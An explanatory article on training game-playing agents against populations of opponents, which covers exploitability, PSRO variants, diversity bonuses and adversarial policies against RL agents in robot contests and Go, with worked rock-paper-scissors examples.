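# Diversity Objectives and Quality-Diversity Methods in Training Against Populations of Opponents

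## Why can an agent trained against many opponents still be exploited?

Programs that learn competitive games, from Go to simulated sumo wrestling, mostly learn by playing against opponents, which may be copies of the program, older versions of it, or a collection of other programs. The choice of opponents matters because the program practices only in the situations they bring about. If an attacker steers the game into other situations, the program may play badly.

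One group of remedies deliberately makes the opponents differ from one another. Some researchers add a *diversity bonus* to the training objective, a term that rewards each new opponent for being unlike those already kept. Others borrow *quality-diversity algorithms* from evolutionary computation, which keep the best solution found of each kind instead of a single winner. Judging whether these methods work requires a few ideas from game theory and a measure of how beatable an agent is.

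### Best responses and exploitability

A *state* is a situation in a game, such as a board position or the pose of two wrestling robots. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A two-player game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest interesting case, with one state and three actions. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

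| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A *best response* to an opponent is a policy that scores as high as possible against that opponent. Paper is the best response to a player who always chooses rock, and it scores 1 per game. Against a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still best, but it wins half the games and loses a quarter, so it scores 0.25 on average. Against a player who mixes all three equally, every policy scores 0 on average. When both players mix equally, neither can gain by changing policy, so their pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium*.

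*Exploitability* turns this into a number: how much a best-responding opponent can gain. It is 1 for always-rock, 0.25 for the rock-heavy mixture and 0 at the equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write it for a pair of policies σ as

$$\epsilon(\sigma)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1,2}\max_{\pi_i}\big[U_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i})-U_i(\sigma)\big]$$

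Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff, $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other player's policy, and $\pi_i$ ranges over every policy player $i$ could switch to. Some researchers add the two gains instead of averaging them, which doubles the value.

Nobody can search all policies in a large game to find the most an opponent could gain, so researchers train an opponent and measure what it gains. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* that this gives only a lower bound. A successful attack proves a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker trained too little or got stuck.

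### From self-play to a population

In plain self-play, the agent trains against its current self, improves, and then trains against the improved version. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. The assumption holds in games they call transitive, where each agent has a single rating and the difference in ratings determines the result. Self-play suits games that are close to transitive because it keeps supplying an opponent of about the right strength.

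In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can keep improving against its latest opponent without becoming any harder to exploit. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and its exploitability stays at 1 throughout. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would reasonably conclude that rock is weaker, because the cycle appears only once scissors is included. For this reason, Balduzzi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about a whole game from the agents found so far.

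The obvious fix is to keep the old policies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that does this, called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. Suppose the *population*, the set of policies kept as opponents, holds rock and paper. PSRO first plays every policy against every other and records the average scores in a table. Here paper beats rock and each ties with itself. PSRO then uses the table to compute a *meta-strategy*, the mixture over the population that the next policy will train against. This is usually the Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the table, which here puts all the weight on paper.

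PSRO then freezes that mixture, draws an opponent from it for each game, and trains a new policy to score as high as it can. This step takes the most computation. Since the opponents no longer change, it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and any reinforcement-learning method can be used. The new policy is scissors. PSRO adds it to the population and plays the missing match-ups, so the next iteration begins with a three-by-three table. The equilibrium is now the equal mixture of all three, and the loop can stop because no reply gains anything against it.

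PSRO's behaviour depends on the meta-strategy. If all the weight is on the newest policy, each new policy is trained only against the one before it, which leads to cycles, as in self-play. With equal weights, PSRO becomes fictitious play, a method from classical game theory. If the weights are the equilibrium of the table, best responses are exact and the game is finite, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game, though it may first have to add every possible policy, as it just did. Lanctot and colleagues also saw that a policy trained only against equilibrium mixtures cannot generalise to parts of the game that those mixtures never reach. As a compromise, they guaranteed every policy in the population a minimum chance of being the opponent.

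How good is a population as a whole? The meta-strategy's exploitability is a poor guide. With rock and paper in hand it is pure paper, which loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, no better than rock alone. Yet the same two policies allow something much safer. Against one-third rock and two-thirds paper, paper earns 1/3, and so does scissors, which beats paper two-thirds of the time and loses to rock the rest. No other mixture of the two does better. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, gave this quantity the name *population exploitability*: the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture that the population Π allows, or

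$$\mathcal{PE}(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi)}\epsilon(\sigma)$$

where Δ(Π) is the set of mixtures. It runs 1, 1/3, 0 as the population grows from rock to all three actions. Yao and colleagues prove that it never rises as PSRO adds policies, and that it reaches zero exactly when the available mixtures include an equilibrium of the full game. The meta-strategy's own exploitability can go up from one iteration to the next.

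### Mistakes that no opponent brings to light

Rock-paper-scissors has only one state, but in larger games an agent may never reach some states during training. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy using the games it has played, so if no opponent ever drives play into a state, no result from that state corrects the policy. The agent's behavior there depends on how its neural network happens to extrapolate from other states.

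Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied the related problem of learning an equilibrium from a fixed record of past games. They showed that it is enough for the record to cover what happens when one side plays its equilibrium strategy and the other plays any strategy, and that no weaker condition is enough. A record of both sides playing their equilibrium strategies is therefore insufficient.

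The proof uses two games in which each player has two actions. The first player's payoffs are the same in three of the four cells, with 0.25 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.75 at the bottom right. The bottom-left cell, which never appears in the data, holds 0 in one game and 1 in the other. The equilibrium is the top-left cell when the missing payoff is 0 and the bottom-right cell when it is 1. A learner cannot tell which game it is in, however much data of this kind it has. Whatever strategies it chooses, in at least one of the games the two players could gain a combined 0.25 or more by switching to best responses.

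The theorem does not rule out self-play, because an agent in self-play gathers its own experience and could reach the missing cell by chance. The condition still shows that the relevant experience includes any situation an opponent could force on a sound player, even with moves so bad that no sensible opponent would try them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that narrowing happens in practice. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares three types of training opponent in a card game. One learner scored 80.5% after playing its current self, 77.9% after playing only a fixed rule-based strategy, and 75.4% after playing a pool of its own saved versions. The order was the same in two further comparisons. The proposed explanation for the lower score after training against the fixed strategy is that this opponent keeps steering games into situations its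 own rules favour, but this is a hypothesis and not a measurement of the states visited. The pool's last place also shows that training against more opponents is not automatically better.

### Attackers that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) made the problem hard to ignore in *Adversarial Policies*. They took ready-made agents for simulated robot contests, froze them, and trained an opponent, called an *adversarial policy*, solely to beat each one. The adversarial policy could play against its victim any number of times but had no access to the victim's network.

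Each victim had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, so it had faced many different policies. The attackers trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as any victim.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

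Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the adversary had found body positions that produced bad actions when fed into the runner's network, rather than becoming good at blocking.

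Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the runner's losses. Gleave and colleagues tested two crude opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay limp. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and humanoid sumo, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. Yet activity inside the victim's network was almost as abnormal against the random opponent as against the adversary. So most strange situations are harmless, and the attacker had to search for the small fraction that do damage. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix the problem with varied opponents, because strange behavior is easy to produce but may rarely include the kind that beats the victim.

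The attack did not always work well. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly with four-legged robots, where the attacker controls fewer of the victim's inputs.

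Retraining the runner against its attacker cut that attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A new attacker then won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues suggested continually adding new agents to a pool of opponents. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) later tested population training as a defence.

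Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied KataGo, a superhuman Go program that can still be beaten by an attack exploiting its misjudgment of the safety of large ring-shaped groups of stones. Its developer had started a small share of self-play games from hand-written positions showing this attack. The program stopped losing to the original attacker, but that attacker, retrained with 8% of the computation spent on the defence, won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same attack. New attackers also beat a version trained through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a program with a different network design.

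Tseng and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play against a single, similar opponent, mainly because they had ruled out the network design, and they identify diversity in training as a gap. Their results also complicate the explanation so far, because KataGo's training did include positions of the dangerous type, yet the correction did not carry over to closely related ones. Reaching such positions in training seems necessary, but a few visits may not be enough.

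### Three things called coverage

Researchers who favour varied opponents often say that variety improves coverage, a word with at least three meanings. *State coverage* is the share of the game's situations that training visits. A designer can change it without changing the opponents. AlphaZero, the self-play system for chess, shogi and Go, starts every training game from the initial position. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead start some games from positions where the agent's evaluation differed most from the eventual result. This raised a well-trained 9×9 Go agent's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while further ordinary training brought no gain. However, the restart positions come from the agent's own games and its search through possible moves, so training still misses regions of the game that neither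 reaches. The win rate against KataGo also does not measure exploitability.

Coverage of *policies* is how much of the range of possible opponents the population represents. Czempin and Gleave argue that many opponents cover this range better, and that a new attacker, which learns in much the same way as they did, will probably land close to one of them. This argument depends heavily on what "close" means. Two blockers can follow different rules and still lead the runner through the same states, if the rules differ only in situations that never arise. A small change to one rule can also lead to states that no other opponent reaches.

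In quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites, coverage is the share of *descriptor cells* that contain a policy. The designer picks a *behaviour descriptor*, a few measured features that determine when two solutions count as different. For a blocker, these might be its average speed and its distance from the finish line. The algorithm divides the range of those features into a grid of cells and keeps the best policy found for each cell in an *archive*. Coverage therefore depends on which features the designer chooses. A grid of speeds and distances has no separate cell for a blocker that lies on the ground in a shape that makes runners fall.

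Diversity bonuses mostly reward differences between policies or between their results, and quality-diversity algorithms reward filling the cells of an archive. But an opponent exploits an agent by reaching states where the agent fails. Does rewarding variety among policies or across cells bring training to those states?

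## Does a more varied table of results mean a less exploitable population?

Each row of PSRO's table of results lists one policy's scores against every opponent in the table, so two policies with different rows must play differently. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers based four diversity bonuses on these rows. The bonuses work for any game with a score, and nobody has to decide beforehand which features of play matter. But a row shows only how a policy scores against opponents already in the table, and an attacker may play like none of them.

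### The gamescape

Balduzzi and colleagues treat each row as a point in space, with one coordinate per opponent. For rock, paper and scissors the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), which form the corners of a triangle. A player who mixes policies gets the same mixture of their rows, so the possible mixtures fill the triangle. The set of all mixtures of rows is the *gamescape*:

$$\mathcal{G}(\Pi)=\Big\{\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{m}_j \;:\; \alpha_j\ge 0,\ \sum_j\alpha_j=1\Big\}$$

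Here $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the row of policy $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight in the mixture. Adding a second copy of scissors makes the table bigger, but the gamescape is still an equivalent triangle. In a transitive game, where policies differ only in strength, the gamescape is a line, and cycles give it more dimensions.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding a policy that beats the population's equilibrium mixture always makes the gamescape strictly larger. No mixture of the existing policies beats the equilibrium mixture, so a policy that does cannot be one of those mixtures. An ordinary PSRO best response therefore enlarges the gamescape without any diversity bonus, as long as it beats the equilibrium mixture.

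They also proved that a population does at least as well as another against any third population if its mixtures include all of the other's. They took this to mean that enlarging the gamescape makes a population stronger. However, the proof compares mixtures of policies, which Yao and colleagues later named the *policy hull*, while the bonuses enlarge the set of mixtures of rows. One population's row mixtures can include all of another's even when its policy mixtures do not, because different policies have the same row when the table lacks the opponents that would distinguish them.

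Low exploitability was not the only goal, and it does not measure everything a larger gamescape offers. An equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors is no safer than an equal mixture of noisy versions that beat their usual targets only slightly more often than they lose to them. But the noisy versions are much less useful against an opponent who always chooses rock. Ordinary PSRO has nothing left to learn once its population contains an equilibrium, even though the gamescape can still grow.

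### Effective diversity counts only wins

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a measure that gives no credit to agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". Their *effective diversity* is

$$d(\Pi)=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\max(M_{ij},0)$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the average score of policy $i$ against policy $j$, and $p_i$ is the weight of policy $i$ in the equilibrium of the table. In words: draw two policies from the equilibrium mixture, let them play, and average the first one's winnings, counting a loss as zero. With rock, paper and scissors, three of the nine equally likely pairings are wins worth 1, so the effective diversity is 1/3. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, which ties with itself, and the effective diversity is 0.

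The algorithm designed to increase this measure is rectified PSRO, or $\mathrm{PSRO}_{rN}$. It starts a new policy from each existing policy that has weight in the equilibrium, and trains it only against the opponents that its parent beats or ties with. The reasoning is that training against opponents that beat the parent makes the policies more alike. For example, rock trained against paper drifts towards scissors, and paper trained against scissors drifts towards rock. Rock trained against scissors instead learns to beat scissors by a larger margin.

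The main test was Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each spread 10 coins over three areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Given the same amount of training, the population from rectified PSRO beat those from ordinary PSRO, a variant that weights all opponents equally, and self-play. Rectified PSRO also won in a related continuous game, where it was the only method whose gamescape grew at every iteration. But Balduzzi and colleagues only played trained populations against each other, and did not search for the opponent that would beat the winner by the most. Self-play also slightly beat ordinary PSRO at Blotto when they kept all its old agents as a population.

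Rectified PSRO can stop before reaching the equilibrium, even when every best response is exact. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) proves this by adding a fourth action, X, to rock-paper-scissors. X scores 2/5 against each of the other three actions, so always playing X is the equilibrium.

Starting from rock, the algorithm adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium of the table becomes the equal mixture of all three. Rock ties with rock and beats scissors, so its successor trains against half rock and half scissors. Rock scores 1/2 against that mixture and X scores only 2/5, so the best response is rock again. Paper likewise leads back to paper and scissors to scissors, so the algorithm adds nothing and stops. Ordinary PSRO would find X at this point, because X scores 2/5 against the equal mixture while rock, paper and scissors each score 0.

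Here, effective diversity falls even though the population becomes less exploitable. With rock, paper and scissors, effective diversity is 1/3 and population exploitability is 2/5. Adding X moves all the equilibrium weight to X, and both measures fall to 0. McAleer and colleagues found that rectified PSRO, which fails in this contrived example, also rarely converged in randomly generated games.

### Expected cardinality counts distinct rows

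In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues objected that weak policies can be stepping stones to strong ones. They also pointed out that overcoming weaknesses had mattered more than amplifying strengths when DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Their bonus therefore depends on every policy, and on losses as well as wins.

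It uses a *determinantal point process*, a rule from physics for drawing a random subset in which similar items seldom appear together. The matrix $L=MM^{\top}$ holds the inner product of every pair of rows. The probability of drawing a particular subset is proportional to the determinant of the matching part of $L$, which equals the squared volume of the box that those rows span. Two nearly parallel rows span a thin box, so the process rarely draws both. The diversity of the population is the average number of policies in a draw, or *expected cardinality*:

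$$\mathbb{E}|Y|=\mathrm{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{1+\lambda_k}$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$, which describe how far the rows extend in perpendicular directions. The measure is 0 for rock alone and 1 for rock and paper. Rock, paper and scissors together have eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0, so the measure is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. It roughly counts distinct policies, so two players who choose rock 99% and 98% of the time, respectively, count as little more than one. But an exact copy can still increase it: adding a second scissors raises it from 1.5 to about 1.67, although the gamescape has not changed.

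Perez Nieves and colleagues proved that a policy chosen to maximise its score plus this bonus strictly enlarges the gamescape, whatever mixture the opponents use. They also added the bonus to fictitious play and proved that the combination keeps fictitious play's guarantee of converging to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, provided that the weight on the bonus shrinks to zero.

Their best evidence comes from a table of results among 888 policies produced during AlphaStar's development. Each policy counts as one action in this test, so finding an exact best response only requires searching the table. PSRO with the bonus reached the lowest exploitability of all the methods compared, using fewer than 50 of the 888 policies, and its exploitability kept falling after the others levelled off. Over 28 tables from real games, it did at least as well as the existing PSRO methods and came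 close to zero exploitability in almost all of them. The proposed explanation is that methods without the bonus kept finding policies they already had.

This supports the bonus, and success was measured by exploitability itself. But a game of choosing one of 888 finished policies has only one state, so it cannot show whether the bonus would lead a learner to positions it has never visited.

### Response diversity measures distance from the gamescape

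If the aim is to enlarge the gamescape, a more direct bonus is the distance by which a new row lies outside it. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, called this *response diversity* and used it alongside a separate bonus for unusual behaviour. For a new policy with row $\mathbf{a}$ it is

$$\mathrm{Div}(\mathbf{a})=\min_{\beta\ge0,\ \sum_j\beta_j=1}\big\|M^{\top}\beta-\mathbf{a}\big\|^2$$

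The minimum is reached at the mixture of existing rows closest to the new row, so a new row inside the gamescape scores zero. Suppose the population holds rock and paper, whose rows against each other are (0, −1) and (1, 0). Scissors has the row (−1, 1). The closest mixture is half of each, (0.5, −0.5), and the squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

This minimum has no closed formula, so Liu, Jia and colleagues train on a lower bound that is easier to compute. On the AlphaStar table, their two bonuses together gave the lowest exploitability of the methods they compared. They also tested Google Research Football, a simulator with eleven players on each side. Exploitability is too hard to calculate in that game, so they used win rates and goal differences instead. The combined method won about 60% of its matches against the other methods.

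### The unified measure, and what the bonuses achieved

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that several of these measures differ mainly in what they do with eigenvalues. Their general form is

$$\mathrm{UDM}(\Pi)=\sum_k f(\lambda_k)$$

where the $\lambda_k$ now come from a table of similarities between policies, and the designer chooses both the similarity function and $f$. With inner products of rows and $f(x)=x/(1+x)$, this is expected cardinality. Taking $f(x)=x$ and weighting the rows by the equilibrium gives something close to effective diversity. The match is loose, because the argument treats maximising a sum of absolute values as if it were the same as maximising a sum of squares. Response diversity falls outside the scheme, since it scores one new policy and not a whole population.

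The choice of $f$ determines which kind of spread scores highest. If one population's rows have eigenvalues 9 and 1 and another's have 5 and 5, both score 10 under $f(x)=x$. Under $f(x)=x/(1+x)$, the first scores 1.4 and the second 1.67, so adding a new direction raises the score more than going further in an existing one. Liu, Yu and colleagues chose a function that levels off in the same way, $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})-1/2$.

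Both teams named Liu tested their bonuses on a game in which each policy is a point on a plane with a ring of humps. The height of each hump at that point sets the policy's weights in a cyclic contest, so a good population has to stay near the humps and cover all of them. The table gives the exploitability of the final population's meta-strategy, summed over both players' gains and multiplied by 100. Pipeline PSRO, which McAleer and colleagues introduced, is a parallel version of PSRO with no diversity bonus.

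| Method | Nine humps, Liu, Jia and colleagues | Seven humps, Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 54.66 ± 0.06 | 33.71 ± 0.37 |
| Rectified PSRO | 54.90 ± 0.10 | 35.11 ± 0.23 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 13.21 ± 0.29 | 2.34 ± 0.43 |
| Expected cardinality | 13.24 ± 0.33 | 2.05 ± 0.38 |
| Response diversity | 13.77 ± 0.40 | not reported |
| Unified measure | not reported | 2.07 ± 0.37 |

The large improvement comes from replacing PSRO with Pipeline PSRO, and neither method rewards diversity. Diversity bonuses make little further difference. With nine humps, response diversity did slightly worse than no bonus, and with seven humps, the differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

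Like Yao and colleagues after them, Liu, Jia and colleagues thought the meta-strategy's exploitability was a poor measure of a whole population. They proposed *population effectivity*, the score that a population's best mixture can guarantee against any opponent. In a symmetric game, this is population exploitability with the sign reversed. Against the strongest opponents they trained, and again multiplied by 100, it was −12.51 for Pipeline PSRO, −12.42 with response diversity and −12.28 with expected cardinality. The bonuses scored better here, but by less than 2%.

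The unified measure has a clearer lead on population effectivity, at 1.81 against 1.12 for Pipeline PSRO. But the true values cannot be positive, because in a symmetric zero-sum game an opponent can always avoid losing on average by playing the equilibrium mixture of the population's own table. The opponents trained for this test lost on average, so they were too weak to find the population's worst case.

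### A useful policy that looks like a copy

Yao and colleagues showed that the gap between rows and policies can reverse the ranking of two candidates. In their example, the second player has rock, paper and scissors. The first player has these three plus an improved version of each, R′, P′ and S′, which beats its ordinary counterpart instead of tying with it. The first player's population so far is S (ordinary scissors), R′ and P′. The two candidates to join it are S′ and a policy that plays ordinary rock half the time and R′ the other half.

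| First player's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| R′ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| P′ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: S′ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half R, half R′ | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

How much can the existing population guarantee? If the first player uses S and R′ with probability 2/5 each and P′ with probability 1/5, the average scores are

- against rock: −2/5 + 2/5 + 1/5 = 1/5
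- against paper: 2/5 − 2/5 + 1/5 = 1/5
- against scissors: 0 + 2/5 − 1/5 = 1/5

No mixture of S, R′ and P′ can guarantee more than 1/5, because each of them scores 1/5 against a second player who chooses rock with probability 1/5 and paper and scissors with probability 2/5 each.

Once S′ is added, an equal mixture of R′, P′ and S′ scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 against rock, and also 1/3 against each of paper and scissors. No strategy in the whole game guarantees the first player more, because a second player who mixes equally holds every policy to 1/3 or less. Adding S′ therefore completes the first player's side of the solution.

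Adding the half-and-half policy leaves the guarantee at 1/5. Against the second player's mixture of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, it scores 1/10 − 2/5 + 2/5 = 1/10, which is below the 1/5 that the other three policies score.

A bonus computed from the table prefers the useless candidate, the half-and-half policy, to S′. The second player's population so far consists of rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two. S and S′ both have the row (−1, 1, 0) against these three opponents. They differ only against scissors, which the population lacks, so S′ looks like a copy of S and its response diversity is 0. The half-and-half policy has the row (1/2, −1, −1/4), which lies outside the gamescape at a squared distance of 3/16.

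The scores in the training objective could still lead it to select S′. Suppose the second player's meta-strategy is the equal mixture of rock and paper, one of the equilibria of the present table. S′ then scores 0 and the half-and-half policy scores −1/4. With a weight of λ on response diversity, the half-and-half policy, though useless, comes out ahead once its diversity advantage of 3λ/16 exceeds 1/4, that is, for any λ above 4/3.

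Yao and colleagues use the example to prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. Adding the half-and-half policy enlarges the gamescape but leaves population exploitability at 2/5, while adding S′ lowers it to 1/3 without changing the gamescape. The remaining exploitability comes from the second player's lack of scissors. In another example, a symmetric game, a candidate that always beats both existing policies enlarges the gamescape but lowers population exploitability less than a policy whose row lies inside the existing gamescape.

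The theorem removes the reason for expecting these bonuses to help in general, because a bigger gamescape means only that the population's results against its present opponents have become more varied. The theorem does not imply that the bonuses usually do harm, and the AlphaStar results suggest that they sometimes help a good deal.

### Rewarding a policy for losing

The half-and-half policy lies outside the gamescape because it does worse against rock and paper combined than any mixture of S, R′ and P′. Its scores against the two add up to −1/2, while the scores of every such mixture add up to at least 0.

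Yao and colleagues warn that a learner may lose deliberately to obtain varied results. A smaller example shows this incentive. The population again holds rock and paper, and we add one of three policies: scissors, a policy that beats both, or a policy that loses to both. The table gives the population's effective diversity and expected cardinality after each addition, and the new policy's response diversity.

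| New policy | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Response diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 1/3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Beats both | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Loses to both | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Expected cardinality is the same in all three cases. Reversing the sign of every score a policy gets leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so this measure cannot distinguish winning from losing. Response diversity is also equal for the policy that always wins and the one that always loses. Effective diversity rewards neither losing nor the dominant policy, and the latter is the flaw that McAleer and colleagues exposed.

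In training, the bonus is added to the policy's score against the meta-strategy, so a policy that wins always ranks above one that loses by the same amount. But the bonus can mislead a learner that cannot find a winning policy. The meta-strategy here is pure paper. A copy of paper scores 0 and earns no response diversity, while the policy that loses to everyone scores −1 and earns 1. If the weight on the bonus is above 1, a learner stuck at paper can improve its objective by switching to that losing policy.

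The training procedure of Liu, Jia and colleagues picks an opponent, favouring those whose results most affect the diversity bonus. It then trains the new policy to score either higher or lower against that opponent, whichever increases the bonus.

They note that the response diversity bonus may lead a policy that starts from a bad position towards worse results. They therefore first train each policy to win, with only the behaviour bonus active, and add response diversity once the policy is competent. In the game with humps, they also reduce the bonus weights as the population grows, from almost full strength at the start to about 30% by the fiftieth iteration.

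This is a reasonable way to address deliberate losing, but it depends on choosing the weight well. When Liu, Jia and colleagues tried each of their two bonuses alone in the game with nine humps, exploitability, measured on the same scale as before, stayed between 14 and 17 at the lower weights. At the highest weights it rose to 31 for one bonus and 63 for the other. In the football simulator, the policy trained with a response-diversity weight of 0.5 won 61% of its matches against ordinary PSRO, compared with 48% at a weight of 0.2 and 49% at 1.0.

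A weight that works well in one game does not carry over to another. The chosen weight for response diversity was 0.5 in football and 1,500 in the game with humps, after reportedly extensive tuning. Tuning for low exploitability is unreliable in large games, where researchers have only a lower bound on it. They can tune for win rate instead, as in football, but a policy that usually beats familiar opponents can still lose to an opponent trained to exploit it.

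No choice of weight or timing helps with S′, because its bonus is always zero when no opponent in the table gets different results against S′ and S. Telling them apart requires an opponent who plays scissors. In this small game, ordinary PSRO adds one at the next step, because the first player's equilibrium policy is P′ and the best response to P′ is scissors. In a large game, the missing opponent may be unlike any policy in either population, and until someone finds it, the policy that would close the gap will still look like a duplicate.

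## Can diversity of behaviour be measured so that more of it never hurts?

A table of results that lacks scissors cannot distinguish S′ from S, although the two policies choose different actions. A bonus that compares policies' actions instead of their scores would distinguish them. The behaviour bonus that Liu, Jia and colleagues used alongside response diversity compares how often each action occurs in each state. Yao and colleagues compare the probabilities that policies give to actions, and they chose their measure so that a more varied population could not be more exploitable.

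### How often states and actions occur

In a small card game, a player checks or bets. If the player bets, the opponent may raise, and the player must then call or fold.

The *occupancy measure* records how often each pair of state and action occurs when given policies play each other. Liu, Jia and colleagues define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)\;\pi(a\mid s)$$

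Here π stands for both players' policies, *a* for their joint action, and $P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$ for the chance that play is in state *s* at step *t*. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The bonus is an *f-divergence* between two of these measures, meaning any of a standard family of functions that quantify how far apart two probability distributions are. The first measure comes from the new policy playing against the opponents' meta-strategy, and the second comes from the population's own equilibrium mixture playing against the same opponents.

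A large game has too many states to list, so Liu, Jia and colleagues use an approximation from imitation learning. A neural network with fixed random weights maps each pair of state and action to an arbitrary output, and they train a second network to reproduce those outputs on pairs from games between the current mixtures. The second network's error is usually larger on unfamiliar pairs, so it can serve as an extra reward at each step. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method can maximise that reward together with the game score. Unlike the bonuses computed from the table, this one directly rewards a policy for reaching unfamiliar states.

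In the football simulator, combining the behaviour bonus with response diversity worked better than using either alone. The policy trained with both won 57% of its matches against the one trained with response diversity alone, and 69% against the one trained with the behaviour bonus alone. It won 78% against ordinary PSRO, 80% against rectified PSRO and 74% against self-play. These figures, from the appendix, average 72%, but the main text gives an average of 60%. The combined method also had the largest goal difference against the simulator's built-in bots. The policy was strong against these particular opponents, but the results don't show that it has low exploitability.

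The behaviour bonus did badly on its own in the game with nine humps, where the meta-strategy's exploitability was 41.13, compared with 13.21 for Pipeline PSRO with no bonus. Population effectivity was almost the same for the two methods, at −12.58 and −12.51, so the population seems to have contained a good mixture that the meta-strategy did not use. The weight on the bonus may also have contributed, since results in this game varied widely with it.

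Yao and colleagues point out a more basic problem with the measure. It compares the new policy with the current equilibrium mixture and ignores the rest of the population. When the population contains rock and paper, that mixture is pure paper. A second copy of rock is then as different from the mixture as scissors is, so it earns the same bonus.

The occupancy measure also depends on the opponents. Suppose that nobody in the card game's current population ever raises. Two players who otherwise play alike then have the same occupancy measure, even if the first would call every raise and the second would fold to every raise. Yet an opponent who raises every bet would beat the second player whenever that player bets.

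Liu, Jia and colleagues justify the measure with a theorem that it identifies a policy uniquely. The probability of an action in a state is how often the two occur together, divided by how often the state occurs. If a state never occurs, this ratio is zero divided by zero, so the measure identifies a policy only in the states that play reaches.

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, also object that these measures can give high scores to differences that do not matter. In their football example, any measure that compares actions will rate a team as novel if one player stands far from the ball and acts at random, even though this does not affect how the team plays. Occupancy measures do not capture how far apart two behaviours are. Two routes across a grid that share no squares count as completely different, whether they run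 side by side or along opposite edges.

Fu and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the states that two policies visit. This measure matched human judgement in their grid, but human judgement may be a poor guide to exploits. Gleave and colleagues' fallen blocker would look no stranger to a person than their limp one, even though the limp one hardly ever won. Someone must also decide which features of a state count towards the distance, and by how much.

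### Why a larger policy hull cannot do harm

Yao and colleagues began with the quantity they wanted to lower, population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability among the mixtures in the policy hull $\mathcal{H}(\Pi)$. If one hull contains another, every mixture in the smaller hull is also available in the larger one. The best choice from the larger hull therefore cannot be worse:

$$\mathcal{H}(\Pi)\subseteq\mathcal{H}(\Pi')\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal{PE}(\Pi)\ge\mathcal{PE}(\Pi')$$

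Unlike the gamescape, the hull depends only on the population's own policies, and exploitability allows the attacker to use any policy in the game.

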